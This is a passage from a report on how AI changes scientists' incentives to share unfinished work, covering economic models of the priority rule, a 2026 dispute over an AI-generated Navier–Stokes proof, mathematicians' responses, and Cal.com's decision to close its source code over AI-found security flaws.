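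Heesen sets out and disputes an argument by the philosopher Michael Strevens that the priority rule aligns a scientist's interests with society's after a discovery but sets them at odds before it. On Strevens's view, sharing unfinished work is a prisoner's dilemma, and scientists would all benefit from a binding agreement to share. Casadevall and Fang (2023), in *Prisoner's science*, also analyse priority and the sharing of laboratory materials as a prisoner's dilemma, but they argue that co-operation is the best strategy for the scientists themselves. Strevens's argument leaves out that scientists can often publish a long project in instalments and claim credit for each, so sharing unfinished work may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

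### Publishing a project in instalments

By the summer of 1958, the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out the principle of the laser but had not built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent. A few months later Gordon Gould filed a similar application and lost to them on priority. But their paper also helped their competitors and set off a race among American laboratories, and in May 1960 Theodore Maiman built the first working laser. *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013) uses this case to ask whether a scientist who cares only about credit should publish an intermediate result.

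In Boyer's model, two equally able scientists work through a chain of steps in a fixed order, and in each period both have the same chance of completing their next step. A scientist who completes a step can publish it and collect the credit, but the rival can then start from the same place. If all steps are equally hard and earn equal credit, publishing each one immediately beats saving them all for the end, whether the contest stops at a fixed date or at the last step. The credit from publishing is certain, while keeping a step secret only gives the scientist a better chance at the next one.

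In Boyer's model, a scientist facing two hard steps does better to hide the first result if the second step earns more than about twice as much credit or is more than about twice as easy. The model's main weakness is that it compares only two strategies, each chosen in advance, so scientists cannot start hiding results in response to a rival who does.

Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, who first published their results in 2014, allow any number of researchers with different abilities and let them delay publication for as long as they like. For a project whose steps come in a fixed order, they show that nobody gains by delaying, provided everyone else publishes at once, if every earlier step u and later step v satisfy

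(R_u · s_u) / (R_v · s_v) ≥ α

Here R is the credit for a step, s is how easy it is, and α is the most able researcher's share of the contestants' total ability. With two equal researchers, α is one half, which matches Boyer's rule of two. With five equal researchers, α is one fifth, so if both steps earn the same credit, hiding is worthwhile only when the second step is more than five times as easy as the first.

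More competitors therefore make publishing more attractive. A researcher who hides step one is betting that nobody else will complete it before step two is done, and each extra competitor makes that less likely. Hiding becomes more attractive when one researcher has most of the ability. A laboratory with nine tenths of the total (α = 0.9) gains by hiding if the second step is more than about 1.1 times as easy as the first. A group can also act as one strong competitor by sharing results among its members and withholding them from everyone else. To make this unprofitable for any group drawn from five equal researchers, the left-hand side has to be at least 0.8 instead of 0.2.

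Hiding results can make research much slower. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes one person a year on average, and a hundred people work on it independently. If everyone publishes each step at once, the project takes about five weeks, because everyone can move on as soon as one person completes a step. If all the credit goes to the last step, everyone hides their results, and the project takes about four years, which is how long the fastest of the hundred needs to complete all ten steps alone. The example comes from Banerjee and colleagues, with specific numbers added. Real projects would slow down less, since a hundred people rarely work a hundred times as fast as one.

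Banerjee and colleagues recommend dividing large projects into small steps and rewarding each in proportion to its difficulty. They assume that someone outside the contest sets the rewards and knows how hard each step is. Errors in judging difficulty matter less when researchers have similar abilities. With five equal researchers, the estimates could be wrong by up to two thirds in either direction before anyone gained by hiding results. If one researcher has nine tenths of the total ability, an error of about 5 per cent is enough to make hiding worthwhile. In practice, no one sets credit this way. Heesen notes that scientists tend to reward a contribution for its value to others, and that whoever puts the final pieces together may get a disproportionate share of the credit.

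### Why sharing can recover when credit is fair

Heesen independently developed almost the same model and drew a stronger conclusion from a stricter condition. He assumes that no later step earns more credit relative to its difficulty than an earlier one. Under that assumption, publishing each step immediately is the only pattern of behaviour from which no scientist can gain by deviating. Scientists might also arrive at sharing without calculating anything. If each occasionally switches between sharing and withholding, and keeps the change when it earns more credit, they end up sharing nearly all the time.

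Heesen adds that the replicator dynamics lead to the same outcome. The community threshold described earlier exists because the payoff from sharing grows with the number of sharers. When credit for partial results is proportional to their difficulty, there is no such threshold, so a community that has fallen into secrecy should resume sharing once credit is given this way. When no credit is available, the earlier warning about recovery still applies.

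Two of Heesen's examples help show what AI might change. Both have two scientists and two steps worth 16 units of credit each. In the first example, one scientist is three times as fast as the other on both steps. Publishing remains the only equilibrium, and the faster scientist expects 24 units and the slower 8. If only the slower one hides, their expected credit falls to 5.75. So a speed advantage on both steps does not by itself give either scientist a reason to hide. In the second example, the scientists are equally fast, but both complete the second step three times as fast as the first. If only one hides, that scientist expects 17 units and the other 15, so both hide.

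An AI system that speeds up every step equally makes shared results easier to exploit, but it does not affect whether Heesen's condition holds. A system that mainly speeds up the last step, such as filling in the details of a proof whose strategy is already known, also makes exploitation easier, and it can make the condition fail unless more of the credit goes to the earlier step. Researchers then have a new reason to hide unfinished results.

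When both scientists hide their results, each still expects 16 units, the same as if both had published. Here mutual withholding harms everyone waiting for the result, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report it harmed the two research groups themselves. Heesen draws the testable prediction that the loudest complaints about secrecy should come from researchers on neighbouring projects, because direct competitors gain when someone fails to share. If Strevens is right, the complaints should come from the competitors, since they are the injured parties to a broken agreement.

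In Heesen's model, every project eventually succeeds, so the total credit is fixed. Strevens allows for projects that nobody ever completes, so sharing can raise the total and scientists have a common interest in sharing. Heesen accepts that this assumption is more realistic and leaves open whether his result would hold under it.

Experiments support part of these models. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* reports a field experiment in computational biology that compared disclosing work in progress with disclosing only finished solutions. Early disclosure steered participants efficiently towards improving existing solutions, but there was a trade-off between reuse and the incentive to contribute. Banerjee and colleagues cite related experiments on Topcoder, a platform for programming contests, in which rewarding intermediate results made problem-solving more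 efficient but also led people to crowd onto the same approach. Banerjee and colleagues' own model predicts the same crowding.

### Work that earns little or no credit

The priority rule covers only what a journal or the community recognises as a result. In surveys Heesen cites, over 90 per cent of scientists recognise the norm of sharing, but compliance drops steeply for material too minor or too detailed to publish, such as raw data and notes on method. Boyer's model suggests that scientists hold back small steps until together they are worth publishing, so withholding is often a delay.

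Pronk and colleagues modelled how much extra credit would make sharing data worthwhile. Without any bonus, researchers in their model always did better by not sharing. Preparing a dataset for others took about 36 days, on top of about 120 days to produce the data and write the paper. When papers with open data attracted 10 per cent more citations, the bonus was too small to make sharing worthwhile. A 40 per cent bonus produced a stable mixture of sharers and non-sharers. The paper's default values imply that the first person to share needs a bonus of about 30 per cent, while the last needs about 46 per cent. The required bonus rises because everyone writes papers faster once there are many datasets to reuse, so spending 36 days on preparation means giving up more papers.

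Forcing researchers to share data may not help. When Pronk and colleagues doubled the preparation time and offered no bonus, a community in which everyone shared had less impact than one in which nobody did. They mention the risk of being scooped but leave it out of the calculation, so their bonuses are probably too low for data that a rival could quickly turn into a paper. They also measure success only by citations and give every dataset the same cost. *Motivating data contributions via a distinct career currency* adds that open data can slow science in the long run if researchers lose the motivation to collect good data.

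Credit also depends on what later researchers do. *Disclosure or secrecy?* (Mukherjee and Stern, 2009) models successive generations of researchers who choose between the two. In the model, the private return from secrecy does not depend on later generations, whereas the return from disclosure depends partly on later researchers using the work. A researcher who expects successors to ignore a published result therefore has less reason to publish it. The assumption that secrecy brings a steady return is weak today. If a later researcher with an AI system can rediscover a secret method with little effort, the secret loses its value, so the return from secrecy becomes uncertain too.

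Jiang, Thursby and Thursby (2012), in *Scientific Disclosure and the Faces of Competition*, interviewed scientists and then modelled a researcher who can share a not-yet-publishable finding with nobody, only trusted colleagues, or everyone. Telling everyone earns some recognition and may attract a collaborator, but it also invites competitors. Better-equipped competitors reduce the researcher's expected payoff, and they reduce it most when the researcher is more capable than they are. If AI raises the ability of newcomers, leading specialists may therefore have the most to lose by talking openly.

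In mathematics and computer science, Jiang and colleagues found many examples of researchers who publicise unsolved problems and invite others to work on them, because opening up a popular area earns them a reputation even if someone else solves the problem. In their model of this case, a researcher with abler colleagues discloses later, after doing more of the work, but others are more likely to join in. The results are preliminary and the interviews informal, but they suggest that researchers in one field could feel threatened when their work becomes easier to exploit, while those in another could welcome the help.

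### A two-step example

In a simple model, a researcher has finished the first of two steps in a project worth one unit of credit. Step one earns a share a of the credit and step two earns the rest. If the researcher publishes step one, n equally able people, including the researcher, compete for step two, so publishing earns a + (1 − a)/n on average. A researcher who hides step one gets all the credit with probability h, the chance of finishing both steps first, and nothing if overtaken, so hiding earns h on average. The table starts with n = 5.

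| Situation | a | h | Publishing earns | Hiding earns | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.50 | Publish |
| AI lets others finish step two at once | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Hide |
| AI also speeds up independent discovery | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Publish quickly |
| Partial results also lose their credit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Hide |

Before AI, publishing step one was narrowly better than withholding it, because the author kept the credit for step one and had a one-in-five chance at step two. When strangers can complete step two as soon as they read step one, the author loses that chance, which was worth 0.12 of the total credit. The loss is at most (1 − a)/n, where a is step one's share of the credit and n is the number of competitors. That limit is 0.03 with twenty competitors and 0.30 with two, so authors in small specialties, who used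 to have few able rivals, stand to lose the most.

The second row also depends on the strangers having something the author lacks, such as a more capable AI system or the money to run AI for longer. An author with the same tools would finish step two before publishing, which might mean only an afternoon of secrecy. Unequal access to AI can therefore encourage lasting secrecy more than AI that everyone can use.

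The third row adds the risk that rivals rediscover step one while a researcher is hiding it. Suppose completion times are random, as in Heesen's model, and let h be the researcher's speed on step two divided by the sum of that speed and the rate at which rivals together rediscover step one. If the two speeds are equal, h is 0.5. If the rivals' speed is about 2.3 times the researcher's, h falls to 0.3, and publishing is again the better choice. If AI doubles both speeds, h does not change.

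Publishing then becomes urgent, and researchers check less. Suppose that checking a result takes two months and that each month there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival publishes it first. The expected loss from checking is about 4 per cent of the 0.4 units of credit at stake, or 0.016. If the monthly chance rises to 20 per cent, the chance over two months is 36 per cent and the expected loss is 0.144. If checking would prevent a one-in-ten chance of an embarrassing error that would lose the researcher 0.5 units, its expected benefit is 0.05. A careful researcher would therefore check when the monthly chance is 2 per cent and post unchecked work when it is 20 per cent.

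In the last row, colleagues stop giving much credit for partial results, perhaps because AI produces so many or because they admire only the finished theorem. Publishing then earns 0.10 and hiding earns more, even though a secret is no safer than before. Without instant completion, publishing would earn 0.28, still less than 0.30.

The example understates the value of hiding, because a researcher whose rival published only step one could still compete for step two. Including this chance in the first row raises the value of hiding by 0.06 to 0.56, compared with 0.52 for publishing. Raising a to 0.45 makes publishing very slightly better again and leaves the better choice in the other rows unchanged. The two choices are therefore nearly equal in the first row, and the direction of each change is more reliable than the exact figures.

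Once others can complete published work immediately, the choice depends only on whether a, the credit for a partial result, is greater than h, the chance of keeping the lead to the end. Cheaper exploitation leads to hurried publication if a is greater than h, and to secrecy if it is smaller. AI that helps finish a known argument raises h for a leader who has the tools, while AI that helps find the argument lowers it. A community has more control over a, because its journals, hiring committees and prize juries decide what counts as a contribution.

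Raising a, the credit for step one, discourages secrecy but also encourages haste. If a doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected loss from two months of checking also doubles, from 0.144 to 0.288. One way to ease this conflict is to date priority from the first posting but withhold the credit until others have confirmed the result. Researchers could then post early without gaining anything from an error, although someone else would have to do the checking.

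## Mathematicians and the risk of being overtaken

Something close to the two-step example happened in public in September 2026. Two mathematicians had finished a result that colleagues saw as a step towards a much more famous one, and were still making the proof readable. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, heard a rumour about their work, gave the famous problem to an unreleased model and published a solution the day after the mathematicians released their result. Within weeks, some mathematicians said they would share less.

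### The Navier–Stokes episode

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. For about ninety years nobody could determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. Two of the four versions in the official statement allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion.

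Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups for simpler fluid equations under a rough external force, without using AI. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, quotes Córdoba as calling their work "pencil and paper". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic but took part privately, extended these ideas using several AI systems, including OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. After a slow year, they obtained blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force on 15 August 2026. A week later they had verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The AI-written argument was almost unreadable, and they wanted to spend weeks rewriting it before publishing.

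OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened next. On 1 September its researchers heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August, and they launched it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, assigning each version of a problem to separate groups of agents. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question without any external force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the launch. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on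 a call with reporters.

Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to correct the rumours and say that he and Alpöge would shortly post results in this area. The mathematician replied with an offer of computing power and asked for details, so that the two sides could avoid competing. On 6 September OpenAI's researchers told Buckmaster that they had a proof for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. By his account, they first said that the model had simply received the problem statement, but it emerged during the conversation that a whole team had been working on it. They proposed that the pair publish the Euler result a day before OpenAI published its own, or that Buckmaster write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge. He declined both. OpenAI says it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority.

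Buckmaster and Alpöge released the Euler proof and two related results on the night of 7 September. Buckmaster apologised for the writing and blamed outside pressure. OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

The two sides still differ over whether OpenAI had more than a rumour to go on. Buckmaster found it suspicious that the company had used an external force, an approach almost nobody else was pursuing. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, but he said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used them and was accusing no one. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American reports that the company's Euler proof used quite different methods from the pair's,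 while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar one. The similarity does not settle the matter, because OpenAI assigned agents to every version of the problem, including those with a force, and the agents could have found the earlier work that Buckmaster and Alpöge started from in a stored copy of the internet.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had published nothing when OpenAI started, but their silence did not protect them because a rumour was enough, much as the news that a transistor was possible would have been enough for Bell's rivals in 1947. They responded by publishing quickly and with less care than they wanted, as the two-step example predicts when a lead becomes hard to keep. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shared their work, and other people completed their programme twice within a month. Buckmaster said publicly that the basic idea was theirs and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields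 Medal. But Baker complained in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that much of the news coverage did not even mention them.

Terence Tao (2026), a Fields Medallist, discussed the consequences for openness on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Anyone can invent endless open problems, for example by asking for a very remote digit of pi, but very few teach mathematicians anything. Tao compared this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Good problems are therefore a shared resource that can be used up, because each one solved leaves fewer for others. He added that nobody can tell which problems are out of AI's reach, partly because the companies do not disclose their failures, so promising problems have become the scarce resource. If a rumour about a problem can prompt a huge computing effort to solve it, mathematicians have a reason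 to stop telling one another about promising directions, and Tao feared that this would do the field serious long-term damage.

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, reported that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company released 722 papers at once, by the count in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

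### Why an outline used to be safe to share

Mathematicians describe unsolved problems, half-formed ideas and whole outlines of proofs in lectures, on YouTube and to visitors they have just met. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) suspects that they have stayed so open partly because producing a proof takes so much effort, even from a complete outline. In the threshold model, the exploitation cost stayed high after the idea became public. A stranger needed rare skills and months of work to use it, and the author had a head start. Auffinger contrasts mathematics with biology, where new instruments produce valuable data and researchers often keep a discovery to themselves until it is complete. This fits his explanation, since a rival can use data almost as soon as they see it.

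Mathematicians also take care not to scoop one another "at the last mile", according to *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026). The letter protests an event at Caltech whose participants would use AI to try to solve open research problems. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised the event $2 million in AI credits. Such a norm works among people who will meet again and who depend on one another's reviews and references. It constrains a company, or a stranger with an AI subscription, much less.

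By 2026, completing someone else's problem had become much cheaper. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the computing needed to find solutions to ten long-open problems at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, so the full cost was higher. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service tier, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, about one attempt in eleven worked.

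Those results came from models that outsiders could not use. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, tested what anybody could do with models on sale to the public. He started with a list of open problems in algebraic combinatorics, his own field, which grew out of a 2022 conference at the University of Minnesota and a blog. He asked Claude which three problems looked most promising for an AI working alone, then ran Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on them. His instructions contained no mathematics, and when the models paused he told them to keep going. In a couple of hours, they produced what looked like solutions to two of the problems. They struggled with the third but claimed some progress on it.

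When he wrote, Anderson had not checked the two solutions carefully or verified them in Lean, so he put "solved" in quotation marks. He thought he might have told a journal editor that the papers were worth sending to referees, and he published the transcripts so that others could judge. Two out of three is not a success rate for the whole list, because Claude chose the problems it considered easiest, but an exploiter would also choose the easiest problems.

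Researchers compile problem lists to focus a field's attention and give students something to work on. Anderson describes such a list as "a bullseye painted on your field". In November 2026 the website Left to Solve was inviting people to use AI agents to solve 57,410 open problems, with a proof checker to judge the solutions. The site also shows that lists can still attract people who want the answers more than the credit, like the researchers whom Jiang and colleagues found publicising problems for others to solve.

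The cost of solving a problem affects who has reason to hide what. Navier–Stokes took millions of dollars and a model that only one company had, so Buckmaster and Alpöge could not have matched the effort. Problems like Anderson's are within reach of anyone who pays for a subscription, including the people who posed them. As in the two-step example, authors who can run the same models first lose little by waiting, but those who cannot pay, or who prefer to work without AI, risk more by describing their plans.

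The priority rule still gives mathematicians a reason to post finished proofs, perhaps a more urgent one than before. Conversations about unfinished work are closer to the threshold model, because their benefit depends on other people being willing to talk. Auffinger says that colleagues who hear an early idea see paths that its author missed and point out obstacles. Tipping is therefore more likely in hallways and seminars than in the publication of finished proofs.

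### What early-career mathematicians report

Auffinger's evidence comes from people he knows. Colleagues told him they would no longer post on arXiv, the free online repository where almost all mathematicians put their papers. He saw trainees rush papers online, fearing that others could quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work. He had begun advising his own students to be extra careful about sharing work in progress. Hurried publication and secrecy both appeared within the same few weeks. The two-step example would suggest this pattern when researchers stand to gain different amounts from a partial result.

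Students and postdoctoral researchers have the most at stake, since they still need results of their own to get a job. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 of them, taken between 17 September and 8 October. About 85 per cent were graduate students, and most were in the United States. The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked colleagues to forward an online form to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. They describe the survey as an informal temperature check, not rigorous data collection. People worried about AI may have been more likely to fill in the form. Almost all the replies came before OpenAI's October release.

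Of the 266 people who answered a question about their careers, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. This measures discouragement, which has many causes besides the fear of being overtaken. Of the 181 who gave details of how they paid for an AI subscription, 62 per cent paid at least partly out of their own pockets, which is relevant to unequal access to AI.

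No multiple-choice question covered whether respondents had begun to share less. Respondents could select which of the problems raised by the community worried them significantly. People of all opinions agreed most on concerns about AI's implications beyond mathematics, the strain on reviewing and unequal access to computing power. Even if many had selected secrecy, their answers would have measured worry about the field, not anyone's behaviour.

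Brandenberger and colleagues published a random selection of about half the written replies, and some of these describe withholding work or ideas. One respondent had become more reluctant to mention even finished papers on social media, expected to be less open about ongoing work, and never typed original research ideas into an AI system. Another used to love discussing work in progress but was now afraid to, after seeing AI-assisted rivals make collaborators' papers worthless. A third wrote that authors can no longer mention open problems or future directions in a paper. A fourth thought that publishing partial results had become impossible, because someone might finish the problem before the paper was accepted.

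The replies also describe how this happens. A research group told a visiting graduate student about some work in progress, and the student later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems, which the group had deliberately been working on without much AI. Some respondents changed what they worked on in response to the risk. One had dropped at least two projects on well-known conjectures for fear that an AI system would solve them after the respondent had spent months on them. Avoiding public problems reduces the number of people who contribute to them, even though it conceals nothing.

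These replies show that some young mathematicians have changed their habits, and they match Auffinger's account of what people hold back. They cannot show how common this is, because the question was open and people with a grievance write more. The replies and Auffinger's account are also both testimony, and people do not always do what they say they will. The number of papers on arXiv would be a poor check, because AI helps people write more papers and fear makes them post sooner, so postings could rise while mathematicians became more secretive. Better measures would be how many new papers end with a list of open questions, how many talks present unfinished work, and whether the keepers of problem lists take them down. Comparing fields would also help, because openness should fall most where AI completes outlines most easily.

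### Arguments that openness will survive

When a mathematician is overtaken, the field still gains the proof. OpenAI presents its releases as a way to advance human knowledge, and other mathematicians can now use both its results and those of Buckmaster and Alpöge. Baker was angry that OpenAI might have scooped its rivals unethically, but he finds AI a great help in understanding mathematics, which he considers the purpose of research. He expects fantastic new mathematics to emerge and thinks people will still want humans to explain it. One of the survey's respondents was relaxed about being overtaken, since "however I get to know is fine".

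The benefit depends on somebody being able to understand the proof. Another respondent had spent several weeks stuck on a project because a relevant AI-generated paper was so unclear that even its main theorem made no sense, and none of its human authors could explain it. According to Gamburd, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof ran to 166 pages with 616,000 lines of Lean, and shortly after its publication nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all. A computer-checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also expect a proof to supply methods they can apply elsewhere. If those methods take years to extract, being overtaken harms the field as well as the person who was overtaken.

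Buckmaster himself was less gloomy about competition. In October he wrote in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) that the race to be first to solve a famous problem was over but that mathematics was not, just as chess survived computers that play it better than people do. If being first no longer earned much credit, mathematicians would lose little when a machine finished their outline, and could talk freely again. However, hiring, tenure and prize committees still reward theorems. Baker reports a growing consensus among journal editors he works with that they should judge a paper by its mathematics, whatever AI contributed. That leaves the committees to work out whom to credit, and until they do, young researchers have to compete for credit as before.

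Buckmaster also argued that AI companies have a conflict of interest, because they collect their customers' unpublished work and grant applications and then compete with those customers. On this view, a mathematician who keeps a draft off arXiv but asks a commercial assistant to check it has still shown it to a possible competitor.

Mathematicians have also been secretive before. Gamburd recalls that in the sixteenth century Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his solution of cubic equations to Gerolamo Cardano only under oath, and that Newton sent his method of calculus to Leibniz as an anagram. Mathematicians treated results as property and protected them by hiding them. Mathematics still advanced, so a return to secrecy would not end it, but Gamburd tells the story as a warning. In his account, openness came from the academies and journals of the Enlightenment and their priority rule, not from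 a natural habit of mathematicians, and it could weaken if they no longer benefited from publishing.

### Declarations and rules for the laboratories

Mathematicians had started to organise before September. A working group of 16 researchers spent eight months on the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics and published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, according to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026). One concern at the time was that companies use a literature that is free to read while keeping their own methods private. Jim Portegies of the Eindhoven University of Technology raised this with Scientific American, which noted that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a system that had solved three competition problems.

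The Navier–Stokes announcement produced a much faster response. On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration argues that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, that companies now use problem-solving as a benchmark, and that rushed announcements of solutions leave no time to cite earlier work. Tao regretted that the signatories had not consulted as widely as the Leiden group had. The declaration calls for urgent action but sets no rules.

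OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They preferred to set up their own body, and nine people, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Hairer added that they had signed nothing restricting their public statements, apart from the obvious duty of confidentiality.

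AGMAI asked mathematicians for advice and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, then sets out what a laboratory should do if it continues. A week later OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice for its October release.

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did or promised on 6 October |
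|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Will continue, and is working to release the model |
| Use scholarly repositories that no AI company controls | Used a GitHub repository and is looking at community-hosted alternatives |
| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | Set up a procedure for revisions and citations, and promised better papers in future |
| Give the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
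| Check proofs formally as far as possible | Published Lean versions of many proofs, with more to follow |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many it failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, through independent nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI moved closer to the group's position on how to release results but rejected its main request. The company's reason is that testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools that scientists can later use. Constantin quotes the advisers as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

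The conditions would help people whose published ideas lead to a machine's proof. If a laboratory has to search the literature and cite what it finds, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa keep more of their credit, and in the two-step example more credit for the first step makes publishing it more attractive. Publishing failures would partly address Tao's complaint that nobody knows which problems are still safe to work on. The group also wants laboratories to document how they came to use AI on each problem, so a company that started work after hearing a rumour would have to admit it. The conditions would not prevent a laboratory from overtaking someone. They also do not apply to individuals, and Anderson needed only an ordinary subscription.

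Other mathematicians rejected the whole arrangement. *Association for Human Mathematics' AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. It accuses OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the Advisory Group while ignoring the group's central request. A boycott withholds help from one exploiter, so it harms colleagues less than general secrecy would. It can deprive the company of expert advice and endorsement, but not of the published literature, and competitors can fill any gap the company leaves.

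Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view on co-operation. Written after 32 people from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, it calls for lasting partnerships with AI companies, guided by mathematicians. On the part of the problem that mathematicians control, it recommends that universities change what they reward, value several kinds of scholarly work, and give credit for taking part in large collaborations. It also includes suggestions for reviewing and hiring that departments could adopt at once.

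Auffinger also wants the community to change how it gives credit. He cites the Bermuda and Fort Lauderdale agreements, in which genome researchers committed to releasing data early, as evidence that a field can do this deliberately, but he does not know what the mathematical equivalent would be. Crediting a well-chosen problem or a sound outline would reduce what its author loses when someone else completes the proof, but a student has to be confident that future employers will honour that credit. A department can announce new criteria quickly, but a student who shares an outline this year may not face a hiring committee for several years, and that committee may be at another university.

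## Attackers, defenders and public source code

Mathematicians who stop describing their plans are protecting their own credit, while Cal.com said it closed its code to protect its customers, whose bookings it holds. A flaw in public code mostly harms the program's users, so the case for hiding the code depends on whether an attacker or a defender is likely to find the flaw first.

### What Cal.com closed

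Pumfleet argued that breaking into an application used to take a skilled hacker and a lot of time, and that people lack the patience to find every flaw. He cited an AI system that found a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD kernel, the core of an operating system known for its security, and produced working attacks within hours. He also complained that each of the new AI security products found different flaws in Cal.com's code, so the company could not tell how many remained.

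Cal.com hid the code that runs its commercial service. According to AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift*, this edition had been "source-available", meaning outsiders could read the code but not freely reuse it. The company relaunched its free code as Cal.diy under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it on almost any terms. It had already rewritten major parts of the production version, including authentication, which checks who is logging in, so attackers who read Cal.diy see only some of the code that now protects customers.

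The project's own introduction, *Cal.diy*, describes Cal.diy as a copy of Cal.com without the enterprise code and sends commercial users to the paid product. Mann's *Cal.diy* quotes a warning that people should use it only for personal purposes. According to Mann's *Cal.com*, a business needs at least 30 users to run the paid version on its own servers.

Some programmers suspected a commercial motive. In *What makes you so sure*, an online discussion of the decision, one commenter wrote that the real problem was competitors who copy a company's product using its own code. AI makes this easier, because a competitor can get around the licence by having it rewrite the code, then copy every later improvement. Someone apparently from the company replied that closing the code hurt the business more than it helped.

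The licence change is mixed evidence on whether the company was worried mainly about copying. The free code moved from a copyleft licence, which obliged competitors to share their changes, to the MIT licence, which does not. A company worried mainly about copying would have had little reason to relax the terms. But it relaxed them only for the part without enterprise features, and competitors would most want to copy those features.

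Cal.com had recent reasons to worry about security. WhyOps, a blog critical of the decision, reports that in January 2026 the firm Gecko Security published serious flaws that its AI tool had found in Cal.com's hosted service. The flaws would have let an attacker take over accounts, and they exposed millions of bookings. The day before the announcement, Cal.com's own blog ran a guest post by the head of another security firm about AI finding flaws faster than teams can fix them.

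Pumfleet hoped to return to open source one day. The company has kept selling the closed product, and OpenAlternative's *Cal.com*, a directory entry, lists Cal.diy as the community edition for personal use. At least one similar company, Discourse, has refused to follow. It makes forum software and hosts forums for customers, and it had developed its code in public for 13 years. In its reply to Cal.com, Discourse (2026) agreed that open-source companies have to adapt to AI but rejected closing the code, even for companies that sell hosted services. Both companies hold customers' data, so they disagree less about the damage an attack would do than about whether hiding code prevents one.

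### Three premises

Closing source code makes sense if AI makes flaws easier to find, attackers benefit from this more than defenders when the code is public, and hiding the code removes the attackers' benefit.

There is good evidence that AI makes security flaws easier to find. The CVE programme, which assigns reference numbers to publicly known flaws, had published 88,601 records by 29 October 2026, 125.3 per cent more than by the same date in 2025, according to figures cited in Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for open-source maintainers. Willison (2026) relays an account from Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. His project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. These figures count reported flaws, not break-ins,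 so they reflect defenders finding more flaws as well as attackers having more to find.

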